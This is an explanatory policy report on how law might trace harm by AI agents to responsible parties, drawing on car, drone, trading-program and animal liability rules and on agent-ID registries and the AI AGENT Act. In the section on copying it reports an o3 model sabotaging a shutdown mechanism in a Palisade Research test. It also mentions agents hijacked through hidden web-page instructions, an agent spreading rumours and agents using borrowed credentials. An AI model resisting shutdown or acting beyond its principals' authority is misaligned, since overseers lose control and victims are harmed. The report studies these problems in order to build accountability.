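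Hit-and-run victims have nobody to sue, so in Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) compensates them, as it does the victims of uninsured drivers. Every motor insurer must belong to the bureau and help fund it, so motorists pay for it through their premiums, according to *Making claims against untraced or uninsured drivers*, a guide by the law firm Harper Macleod. MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* says the bureau made such payments voluntarily for some years before signing its first agreement on untraced drivers in 1969. But New Law Journal points out that the agreements assume there is a driver, so the victim of an uninsured driverless car could fall outside them. The UK government is working with the bureau to close this gap.

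### Germany and California

Under German law, a vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) is strictly liable for injury and damage the vehicle causes. The keeper is roughly the person or company that runs the car and bears its costs, and must carry insurance, so in practice the victim claims from the keeper's insurer. This rule, in section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, is much older than driverless cars and already applied whether or not a driver was at fault. If a thief takes the car, the thief is liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper stays liable as well if its carelessness made the theft possible. Lawmakers could use the same rule for an AI agent that a stranger has hijacked with instructions hidden in a web page.

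Since 28 July 2021 Germany has allowed cars without drivers in approved operating areas. A natural person must act as technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. A company cannot fill this role, but it can employ the person who does. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lists the supervisor as a new liable party alongside the car's keeper. In less automated cars, whoever switches the system on still counts as the driver, even when they are not steering, under the Road Traffic Act as reproduced in Haufe's *Verkehrsvorschriften*.

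Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, object that a private person who wanted a driverless car for their own use could hardly meet the duties the law puts on keepers. The government did not expect private citizens to be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future, according to its 2021 bill in the Bundestag's records. But sole traders and consumers already use AI agents, so a law that copied the German keeper's duties in full would either exclude these people or go unenforced.

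If nobody can find a vehicle's keeper, a guarantee fund pays. EU law has required something like this since the Second Motor Insurance Directive in the 1980s. According to i-law, the directive aimed to give victims of unidentified vehicles protection equivalent to that of other victims.

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. Restriction or suspension is a bigger threat than a traffic fine to a firm whose whole business depends on the permit.

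The company is easy to find because it needed the permit to put the car on the road, and to get one it must show $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own assets. The same statute lets emergency officials order the company to clear its cars out of an area within two minutes. This may be the closest traffic law comes to an order to switch off an agent.

### Drones in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register nearly every drone except recreational ones weighing 250 grams or less, and to mark the registration number on the outside. For commercial flights, its rules make a human "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for the operation. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to move that responsibility to the operating company for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where a human pilot has the least to do.

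People on the ground can't read a number painted on a drone 80 metres up, so the FAA also requires remote identification, which it has enforced since March 2024. A registered drone must broadcast an identifier, its position, height and speed, and the location of its control station, or of its take-off point if it uses an add-on transmitter. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but it doesn't contain the owner's name. The FAA can match the identifier to the register and share the result with the police.

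This split between a public identifier and a restricted register partly addresses Hadfield and colleagues' worry that a register of agents would expose sensitive information, but people near a drone can still learn where its pilot is standing.

The American rules are weaker on payment. Federal law does not require drone operators to carry liability insurance, so a person hit by a drone has to sue the pilot or operator under state law and hope the defendant can pay. No federal fund compensates victims who cannot identify the operator. Someone who builds a drone from parts and leaves out the transmitter escapes the system, although a police officer who sees the drone but receives no signal will know that something is wrong.

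### Trading programs in the European Union

Trading programs are the closest of these cases to AI agents. They are software, a firm can run hundreds of them, and they act too fast for anyone to watch. The EU regulates them through MiFID II, a directive that has applied since January 2018, and the technical regulations under it.

An exchange must make its members flag every order that a program generates, showing which algorithm created the order and which person initiated it. The trading firm must be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for each order it sent. When firms report completed trades to regulators, an algorithm's identification code must be unique to that set of instructions or trading strategy and stay unique over time, so a firm cannot reuse a faulty program's code for a new one.

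Firms must test their programs, monitor them as they trade and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. They also need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for these duties. If a broker lets clients use its membership to send orders straight to an exchange, the broker must make sure that they comply too.

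A trading firm is normally bound by whatever its program buys or sells. The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. A kill function would have limited the loss, but it could not have undone the trades already made.

MiFID II has no fund for victims of untraceable trading programs and has little need for one, because an exchange accepts orders only from its members and the clients they let in. An anonymous program cannot trade there. If the shop and its supplier in the invented case had dealt through an online marketplace with similar rules, the cancellation would have arrived with the sub-agent's code and the name of the employee who set the task. The marketplace could also have frozen every cancellation from the shop once the supplier complained.

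### Animals and the canine framework

In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable for any damage it does. For a dog or a horse, strict liability applies only under three conditions. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause if unrestrained, or that was likely to be severe. It must have come from a trait that is unusual in the species or that appears only at particular times. And the keeper must have known about the trait.

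These conditions are broader than they look. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field and caused a car crash. The House of Lords held the keepers liable, although they had fenced the field with reasonable care, because horses bolt when they panic. Many AI agents would also meet these conditions, since they behave well on most tasks but badly in circumstances that deployers can read about in published incident reports. Some American states impose strict liability for dog bites by statute, while others require the victim to show that the owner knew the dog was dangerous.

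The Act's definition of a keeper is also worth copying. A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or the head of the household if the owner is under 16. A person who gives up an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on, so abandoning a dog doesn't end liability for its bites. Fagan, drawing on Tyler Cowen, discusses people disowning an agent on purpose, and the same rule would remove much of the temptation to do so.

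Dogs in England must have a microchip linked to a database with the keeper's details, and in public places they must wear a collar with a name and address on it. A council officer can seize a stray and, after seven days, sell it, give it away or have a vet destroy it. There is no equivalent of the Motor Insurers' Bureau for dog bites, so a victim who cannot trace the keeper bears the loss.

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has built a way of classifying AI agents on this part of the law, together with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph. Their "canine agentic framework" rates an agent on its dangerousness and on its "domesticity", meaning its tie to a responsible party. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview with Weinstock, gives an example of each type:

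- A Pomeranian is low in danger and has a clear owner. Air Canada's chatbot is the example.
- A pit bull is dangerous but has a clear owner, as with an AI system that an army uses.
- A fox has no owner and does little harm. Weinstock's example is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code.
- A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, like an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and answers to nobody.

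The four types call for different treatment. Harvard Magazine traces them to medieval England, where people left foxes largely alone, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners and set out to exterminate wolves. Weinstock and his colleagues want regulation that keeps dangerous ownerless agents away from anything they could seriously damage, though they don't necessarily want to exterminate them. Weinstock also describes strays, agents that somebody set running for a task and then forgot.

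The framework is a good way to decide where strict rules are justified, and it fits the view that only consequential actions need an identified responsible party. Its weak point is the idea of domesticity, which in the Harvard Gazette interview covers both whether someone is responsible for the agent and how far anyone can control it. An agent can have a responsible owner and still be out of control. Harvard Magazine presents the break-in at Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, which admitted it, so a victim of the attack knew whom to sue. The agents were closer to pit bulls that had got out of the yard. The law makes the owner of a loose pit bull pay and requires a better fence, which is different from how it deals with a wolf.

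Unlike a dog, an agent can also change type. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The shop's purchasing agent might count as a Pomeranian while it only drafts orders and as a pit bull once someone lets it pay for them. A regulator would therefore have to classify the agent's permissions as well as the agent itself.

### The rules side by side

| System | Who answers | How others identify that party | Who pays first | If nobody turns up |
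|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, Britain (2024 scheme not fully in force) | Insurer to the victim; authorised entity to the regulator | Number plate and insurance records; public register of authorisations | Insurer, which can then recover from others | MIB covers human drivers; the gap for uninsured driverless cars remains open |
| Driverless car, Germany | Keeper, even without fault; technical supervisor for their own failures | Number plate and vehicle register | Keeper's insurer | Guarantee fund |
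| Driverless car, California | Company with the permit | Permit records | Company or its insurer, with $5 million of cover | Unlikely for a car with a permit |
| Drone, United States | Remote pilot or operator | Registration number and radio broadcast | Pilot or operator, perhaps without insurance | Victim bears the loss |
| Trading program, EU | Trading firm | Flags on each order and the firm's own records | Trading firm | Rare, since only members and their clients have access |
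| Dog, England | Keeper, including one who abandoned it | Microchip database and collar | Keeper | Council can seize the dog; victim bears the loss |

### What carries over to AI agents

Number plates, microchips and drone registrations depend on cars, animals and drones being hard to duplicate. A second car costs about as much as the first and takes time to build. An AI agent can be copied 400 times in the time it takes to start 400 programs, and each copy would carry the same identifier, like 400 cars with one plate. The EU's trading rules are better suited to this problem because they require each order to be identified as well as the program behind it. For an AI agent, that would mean labelling each running copy and its important acts as well as the product the vendor sold.

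Copying also complicates insurance. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels one order in 100,000 and handles 1,000 orders a year. One agent then makes an error about once a century, but 400 copies make about four errors a year. Because the copies share the same flaws, one misleading email could also cause all of them to make errors in the same afternoon. Insurers face a milder version of this problem with cars that run identical software, but they know roughly how many cars there are and how far each can travel in a day. A premium per agent would make little sense, but one based on the number and value of the agent's transactions might work.

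Location also makes software agents harder to control than cars or dogs. A police officer can stop a car, a council can hold a dog in a kennel, and Britain can authorise a self-driving car for certain roads only. An agent that harms a British business may run on a server in a country whose courts will not help, and it may never have had a British authorisation to withdraw. The trading rules suggest that a better approach is to control the points where an agent needs somebody else's cooperation. An exchange can refuse any order that does not come through a member, wherever the program runs. Banks, online marketplaces and cloud companies could do something similar, but this would not stop an agent that avoids them or uses websites open to anyone.

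The parts of an AI agent are also harder to identify in advance. Under the 2024 Act, a car's "equipment" includes software and electronic devices outside the vehicle that interact with it, so one company answers for the whole system. This works because somebody assembled the system before the regulator approved it, whereas an AI agent may choose its sub-agents halfway through a task. The MiFID II rule on bought-in software is easier to adapt because it leaves the trading firm responsible for whatever it uses. Applied to agents, the rule would make the deployer answer for any sub-agent its agent calls on, and leave the deployer to recover losses from the other parties.

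Britain's test for traffic infractions could not be applied unchanged to agents that hack. The test seems appealing because it does not depend on what the software intended. But many traffic offences require no proof of intent, while hacking offences generally depend on what the intruder knew or meant to do. Without proof of the state of mind of the human imagined in the agent's place, there would often be no offence. Lawmakers would have to write a separate rule that defined forbidden access by what the agent did. The test helps even less with ordinary commercial mistakes, because purchasing has no equivalent of the highway code.

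Agents may also be harder to stop safely than cars. German law requires a driverless car in trouble to stop in the safest place it can find. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all. An emergency stop for agents would therefore need a way to reverse or complete what they had begun. The kill function used in trading does not do this for executed trades.

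The easiest of these rules to copy are the British rule that an insurer pays the victim before anyone argues about fault and the English rule that an animal's last keeper stays liable. Neither depends on the agent having a body or staying in one place, though the first requires an insurer and the second requires a known keeper to begin with. Advance authorisation, as for driverless cars, is much more burdensome. It seems justified for a small class of highly dangerous agents, but not for an agent that tidies an order book.

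At common law, the owner of a female animal normally owns her young, even if the litter was unplanned. A similar rule for AI agents would make whoever is responsible for an agent responsible for its copies and sub-agents, contrary to Cowen's suggestion that some of them have no owner. Weinstock accepts this rule as the starting point, but he expects chains of thousands of agents in which nobody can connect the last one to a person. Animal litters are easier to trace, because a dog breeder can usually tell which puppies came from which mother and has about two months' notice of their birth.

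## Giving each agent an identifier tied to a legal person

An agent ID is a verifiable identifier that lets others trace an agent to its responsible party. Any program can put a company's name on a message, so the ID has to use something an impostor can't reproduce. Current designs use cryptographic keys, backed by a registry that records who is behind each agent or can help others find out.

### How an agent ID works

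A victim needs to connect the harmful act to an agent, and that agent to a legal person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) treats these as separate links that a court puts together. The victim still has nobody to sue if a perfect recording shows an unknown agent, or if a complete register lists every agent but nobody can tell which one committed the act.

Suppose the shop wants an ID for its purchasing agent. It first proves its own identity to a registry, much as it would to open a bank account. If the registry accepts a false identity, the later steps will lead to the wrong person, however good the cryptography is.

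The agent's software then generates two mathematically related long numbers, a private key and a public key. The agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced a signature and that nobody has altered the message since, but cannot feasibly work out the private key. The registry issues a credential, a signed statement that the public key belongs to an agent with a verified principal.

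Next, the shop signs a statement of what the agent may do. The statement might allow orders of up to $5,000 each from listed suppliers until the end of the month, and the shop can revoke it sooner. When the agent starts a sub-agent to tidy the order book, it can pass on a narrower authority, to read and sort entries but not cancel them. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which one copy of an agent may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.

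When a message arrives, the supplier's system checks the signature, the credential and the limits, and confirms that the shop has not revoked the agent's authority. In the invented case, these checks would have prevented the $200,000 loss, because the sub-agent had no authority to cancel anything. The supplier already knew who its customer was, so the signed limits would have helped it more than the identifier.

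The supplier keeps the signed message as evidence. If the ID does not show the principal's name, a court can order the registry to disclose it. Designers must choose whether an agent identifies itself once per session, once per request or in every message. More frequent signatures make more acts traceable, but they give each company a fuller history of what the agent has done.

A valid signature also does not close the "legal attribution gap". Blycha and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's software can restrict an agent to the files, websites and credentials its deployer has listed, but the agent can still do something its principal never authorised. For example, the shop's agent needs permission to edit the order book, and that permission often lets it delete entries too. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose tying each registered agent to signed legal documents that define its authority.

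### Earlier proposals

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), in which Alan Chan and others proposed identifiers for AI systems and criteria for making them accessible and verifiable. In 2025 South and others proposed "authenticated delegation", which builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Those standards identify the human user but provide little information about an agent acting for that user. South and others added a token containing the agent's identifier, its capabilities and the details of the delegation.

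The Agent Name Service, also from 2025, finds an agent by its name, roughly as the internet finds a website. Lin and colleagues object that such systems show that an agent is a recognised entity but don't tie its acts to a person who would be liable. Common rules have been slow to develop, and *AI Identity*, a review published in April 2026, found no technical standard that covered a delegation from start to finish.

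### The August 2026 workshop's design

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies met on 8 and 9 August 2026 to work on infrastructure for agents. They designed an ID system, which Hadfield and colleagues report. The system centres on a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which connects an agent to a legal person without revealing who that person is. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two suppliers could not discover that they share a customer by comparing records.

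An agent gets an identifier by registering with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which would normally include the models it uses and the tests they have undergone, the company that provides it, the principal's identity, what the agent may do, and who approved those permissions. Some profiles would also briefly describe the agent's goal.

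Counterparties decide how much identifying information they need about an agent. A café might ignore identity for a $30 order, a supplier might confirm that an identifier exists before accepting a $5,000 order, and a bank might ask for the principal's name before transferring $200,000. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process if the agent causes harm.

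Hadfield and colleagues say that companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body. This makes the system easy to start, but companies could also easily avoid it. Its privacy protection depends on counterparties not demanding names, and a large marketplace could refuse any agent whose principal will not share theirs. If most marketplaces did this, the pseudonym would protect very little.

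### China's split-knowledge design

China's national agent-identity layer is designed to hide the principal's name from every business and split the means of finding it between two state bodies. A paper by He and colleagues calls this "split-knowledge binding". The group includes the system's architect and staff of institutions that operate it, and the lead author's company owns shares in the joint venture that runs the platform. They wrote the paper before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it describes how the system should work and gives no figures on use.

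A person who wants to link an agent to their identity first passes an identity check, including a facial scan, with a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry confirms to the State Information Center (SIC), an institution under the state planning agency, that the person is real, and sends a reference number but no name. SIC then links the reference number to the agent's public key. For a company such as the shop, a national business-registration service does the identity check.

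When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it has a verified principal, and the service keeps a record. To find the principal, a legal authority compels SIC to hand over the reference number and then compels the ministry to match it to a name. This process keeps the principal's name from SIC and the agent's identity from the ministry.

This gives good protection against businesses, which have no names to leak or sell. It also limits a hacker or dishonest employee at either body to half of what they need. But it gives very little protection against the state, which can compel both bodies. He and colleagues admit that only law and policy guard against an improper request.

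He and colleagues also concede that a cryptographic threshold scheme would resist abuse better. Such a scheme could split the ability to identify people among five institutions and make identification mathematically impossible unless three of them cooperated. They did not use one because that would have required rebuilding the national identity service. They would use a system like theirs only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts effectively restrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China meets those conditions.

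SIC can also block all of a person's agents without knowing who the person is, if an authorised government agency formally requests it. Services that check credentials at every call would then reject the agents' next call. He and colleagues leave open which agencies may request a block and whether the person can appeal.

China has also begun issuing identity codes under seven national standards for connecting agents. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at a conference in July. They do not say whether these codes use the split-knowledge design.

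### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues designed Binding Agent ID to deal with stolen keys. A thief who copies an ordinary agent's private key can run a different program and sign its output as the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that most systems treat an agent's identity as a label or reputation score that comes from outside. Binding Agent ID makes the program part of the identifier. A mathematical function reduces the agent's code and settings to short fingerprints, which change if anyone alters either one. The identifier combines these fingerprints with the user's ID and the agent's name.

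Lin and colleagues use the example of an agent buying a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer's agent first has to prove that its owner is operating it. A camera captures the owner's face, and software turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, *a*, and compares it with a stored list, *b*. The owner passes if

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold set in advance. The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The agent then proves that its settings match a record on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite. Finally, it proves that each step of the task followed the registered program and that any answers from an outside AI model came from the genuine server.

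These are zero-knowledge proofs, which let the merchant confirm each claim without seeing the face or the code. Each new proof confirms the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder steps afterwards.

The proofs are slow to produce. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face check took 15 seconds, the settings check 31 seconds and each of three turns in the conversation about 40 seconds, or roughly 2 minutes 43 seconds in total. The merchant could check any proof in less than a tenth of a second. The proof grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn, and at that rate it would reach about 25 megabytes in a task with 100 turns. Such delays and proof sizes might be acceptable for an occasional large order, but not for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

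Confirming that the right program ran does not show that it acted correctly. The shop's sub-agent could have passed every check when it cancelled the orders, because it was the genuine program working for its genuine owner. The face check also would not protect an agent from malicious instructions hidden in a web page it reads later.

The three designs reveal different things to different people:

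| | Workshop design | China's split-knowledge design | Binding Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | That a legal person is behind the agent, plus any profile details it may query | That the agent has a verified principal, and the agent's permanent address | The agent's fingerprint, its permissions and the user account that owns it |
| Registry | The principal and the profile, unless an escrow holder keeps them | SIC sees which agents share an owner; the ministry can match a reference number to a name | No central registry; an approved institution checks the user's identity |
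| General public | Nothing by default | The agent's address | Which agents belong to which user account |
| Court or police | Whatever due process allows | The name, after compelling both bodies | The account immediately; the name probably through the institution that checked it |

The public record in Binding Agent ID may reveal more than its users expect. An account doesn't have to show a real name, but in one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the user's ID includes the name of a laptop retailer and its sales division. Anyone who connects an account to a person can look up all the agents bound to that account.

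The workshop design looks the most practical for ordinary trade, mainly because counterparties can skip checks they don't need. Proof of which code ran would be worth adding for agents that move large sums.

### Why copying breaks "thick" identity

All three designs are mainly meant to establish thin identity, meaning which human or company is behind an act. Arbel and colleagues contrast this with thick identity, which is about whether an agent is the same one over time. They would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They favour direct penalties, which would deter an agent only if the penalties affected the goals that led to the harm.

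They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin cares only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, but an outsider can't tell which case applies.

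Software makes it much harder to establish which agent did what. Suppose the shop runs 40 copies of its purchasing agent to clear a backlog. They start with the same model, instructions and memory, so none has a better claim than the others to be the original. By the evening they have dealt with different suppliers, and their memories differ. The vendor then merges the memories of two copies into one agent. Over the following year the vendor replaces the model and the shop rewrites the instructions, until nothing is left of the agent that the shop first installed. A court that wanted to punish "the agent that cancelled the orders" would have no obvious way to identify it.

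Researchers cannot reliably read an AI system's goals from its weights, so inspecting the model would not settle the matter. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about what happens to their copies. The evidence is weak because a model might react to dramatic wording without having any stable attitude towards its copies.

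Thin identity still works after ordinary copying because all 40 copies have credentials that lead to the shop. But copying may defeat spending limits. If each copy is authorised to spend $5,000 a day, together they can spend $200,000, and every supplier will see a valid credential. To prevent this, the registry or the shop's bank would have to keep a running total of spending across all the copies. Merging can weaken thin identity itself. If the shop's agent merges with another company's, two principals may be behind a single act.

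Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to record each agent's ancestry and authority, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. This seems a better aim than deciding which copy of an agent is the real one. A bank can check that a credential covers a payment without knowing whether two copies count as the same agent. Arbel and colleagues accept such checks for everyday transactions, and hope that companies run by agents will supply thick identity.

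### Stolen keys and borrowed credentials

A thief who has the purchasing agent's private key can send orders that pass the ordinary checks. The theft may be discovered when a supplier has a signed order that is missing from the shop's records, or when one key is in use in two places at once. The second sign is useful only if each legitimate copy of the agent has its own key, because otherwise the shop's 40 copies would also be using one key in several places.

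The shop can revoke the key once it notices, but this protects only counterparties that check again. A supplier that checked once a week could keep accepting fraudulent orders for several days after the revocation. China's design allows a check at every call.

Credentials can also mislead even when they haven't been stolen. An employee might let the agent use her own password because this is quicker than registering it. The supplier's records would then name her, and the only sign of an agent might be 300 orders placed at three in the morning. Agents can also use names that aren't theirs, so a name in a log proves nothing without a signature that someone can check. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home assistant, the logs contain an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody admits to running.

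### Shell principals and sub-agents without IDs

A registry can correctly verify a principal's identity even when that principal has no real connection with the agent. He et al. expect people to recruit, pay or coerce others into passing the identity check, because real-name systems have regularly produced black markets in verified accounts. In the Chinese design, a person who passes the check once can link any number of agents, so one recruit may be enough. A business can use a shell company with no assets for the same purpose.

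The trace then ends with somebody who cannot pay or explain what the agent was doing. Dozens of unrelated agents under one newly verified principal would be an earlier warning. SIC could notice this because it sees which agents share an owner, but a supplier in the workshop design could not, because the identifiers that protect honest principals also hide that information.

Sub-agents cause a different problem because, in the Chinese design, those that use their parent's connection to the identity system also share its key. A signature on the cancellation would therefore identify the shop, but it would not show whether the purchasing agent or its sub-agent was responsible. That may not matter to the supplier, but it will matter to the shop if it wants to recover money from whoever built the faulty agent.

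If a sub-agent has no credential, the supplier's log will contain an unsigned action, or the trail will stop at the last agent that had an ID. Giving each sub-agent its own narrow credential would fix both problems, but it would also create a lot of records when an agent starts thousands of sub-agents a day.

### Agents that never enrol

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can build an agent on it without registering. He et al. say that linking an agent is voluntary under current Chinese law, and the workshop design also begins with voluntary adoption. Pressure to enrol comes from services that turn away agents without IDs, and grows as more services do so.

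A missing credential doesn't show that a request comes from an unregistered agent, because human visitors don't have credentials either. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic was already non-human. If a website blocked every request without a credential, it would lose its human customers, but if it let them all through, it often couldn't tell people from agents.

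A law that required registration could punish people who didn't enrol their agents, but investigators would still have to find them.

### Tracking ordinary users

An agent's records can reveal a lot about its owner. In the Chinese design, an agent has the same public address everywhere, so services can pool their records into a history of the agent. The history omits the owner's name, but He and colleagues note that an agent that books one household's appointments can reveal which household it serves. SIC can also combine the records of all of one person's agents into a profile. Giving each agent a separate reference number would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to trace or block all of a person's agents at once.

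Issuers may still be able to track people who hold their own credentials. The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users choose what to disclose, and EU law forbids the issuer from tracking them without permission. But He and colleagues argue that credentials in current formats carry the same issuer signature every time they are used, so an issuer that saw a credential being used could recognise the user.

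Governments may also extend tracing from serious crime to minor offences or civil disputes. This could be hard to detect because, in the Chinese design, neither state body notifies the person identified, and each logs only its own step. He and colleagues recommend giving an independent body access to both logs and regularly publishing the number of traces. A sharp rise in that number would be a warning, but a low number might only mean that few people use the system.

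The facial scan can also wrongly reject people, and face-recognition systems make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others. Anyone wrongly rejected cannot link an agent to their identity, and will be able to use an agent in fewer places as more services require credentials.

Privacy for principals also disadvantages victims. Under the Chinese design, a marketplace can ban an agent, but its unnamed owner can link a new one. A victim cannot look up the owner, so they have to persuade the authorities to start a trace. A supplier that has lost $200,000 might manage this, but a customer who has lost $40 probably won't.

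## Registers of agents in proposed and enacted law

Companies can set up a registry for agent IDs without legislation, but only a law can make everyone use it. Governments have announced or adopted schemes that cover quite different things. New York registers companies that train the largest models, a bill in the US Senate would register companies that provide agents to consumers, and Estonia's plan covers an agent's authority to act for somebody in government systems.

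### Choices in designing a register

A register of developers would be short and easy to maintain, but all of a developer's customers would share one entry. A register of models has a similar weakness, because thousands of businesses may run the same model. A register of the companies that provide agents would narrow the search for the source of a mistake, and a register with an entry for each agent could identify the business running it.

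Registering each agent separately would also create the most work. If the shop's agent started 300 sub-agents a day and an employee took two minutes to enter each one, registration would take ten hours a day. Such a register would have to accept automatic entries or treat sub-agents as part of the agent that started them.

Lawmakers also need to decide what triggers the duty to register. The duty could begin when a vendor sells an agent, when a deployer switches it on, or only when the agent gets the power to spend money. A late trigger exempts low-risk agents, but a deployer can change an agent's permissions quickly and may not realise it must now register the agent.

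A government regulator can punish false entries and order people to answer questions. Private bodies may work faster, but their income comes from the companies they check. If anyone can search the register, the supplier can look up an agent's owner without a lawyer, but competitors can also find out which agents the shop uses. If only regulators and courts can search it, the supplier has to persuade one of them to look up the owner.

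Owners also need a reason to register their agents. A fine deters only owners who expect to be caught. Banks and marketplaces could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The law could also reward registration, for example by limiting a registered owner's liability, though people with something to hide would probably still not register.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, in July. It is mainly a competition measure. Large online platforms would have to give access to agents that people choose to shop, post and manage accounts for them. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), dominant platforms could otherwise shut out competing agents or steer users towards their own products. In return for access,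 the companies behind the agents would have to register.

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) covers consumer-facing platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Before an agent uses such a platform's interface for agents, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A provider is anyone who offers or operates these agents, including a person who runs one only for themselves. Because providers register rather than individual agents, one entry could cover a million agents, although Warner's office describes a registry of trusted agents.

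The threshold is based on how many customers the platform has, not how many users the agent has. An agent with ten users therefore needs a registered provider if it shops on a giant marketplace, while one with ten million users does not if it deals only with smaller sites.

The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or a private certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly bar the agent from the platforms during that time, so a dishonest provider might get six months of access before anyone checked its claims.

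The main duties resemble a trustee's. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* groups them as loyalty, care and restraint with data. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person would in its position. It may not use the user's data for advertising or profiling, and no contract can waive any of these duties.

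The draft places these duties on the agent itself, which cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of breaches by an agent counts as the provider's own, though one wrongful cancellation might not amount to a pattern. When the FTC imposes a fine, it must treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that affected 3,000 customers would count as 3,000 violations. The FTC can also deregister the provider, which would let every large platform refuse the provider's agents.

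A provider approved by a recognised certification body is presumed to comply with the duties, and the FTC would need evidence to overturn that presumption. The certifier must publish standards at least as strict as the Act's and reassess providers periodically. No single provider or platform may own or control the certifier or supply more than half of its revenue, though all of its revenue could still come from the industry.

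If the shop's agent dealt with the supplier through a marketplace large enough to be covered, the vendor would have to register. That could help the supplier, which already knows the shop and needs a defendant with more money. But the draft doesn't require the FTC to make the register public, and it doesn't give the supplier a right to sue the vendor for breaking the Act. The duty of loyalty protects the shop. Users, platforms and agents may complain to the FTC, but injured outsiders may not, so the supplier could complain only if it counted as a user of the marketplace.

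Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, notes that the draft bill does not allocate losses when an agent with valid credentials acts without authorisation. The bill also does not determine when an agent can legally bind its user. It leaves some of this to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

The draft would help more if several companies' agents were involved. The shop's agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the shop's express and specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties. A court would at least have a record of which companies the shop had agreed to. But Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user. If the shop's agent logged in with an employee's password,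 it would not use the separate interface that triggers registration.

The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation on 21 July. It was still in committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. Senators left for the pre-election recess in October without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Warner would probably have to reintroduce it.

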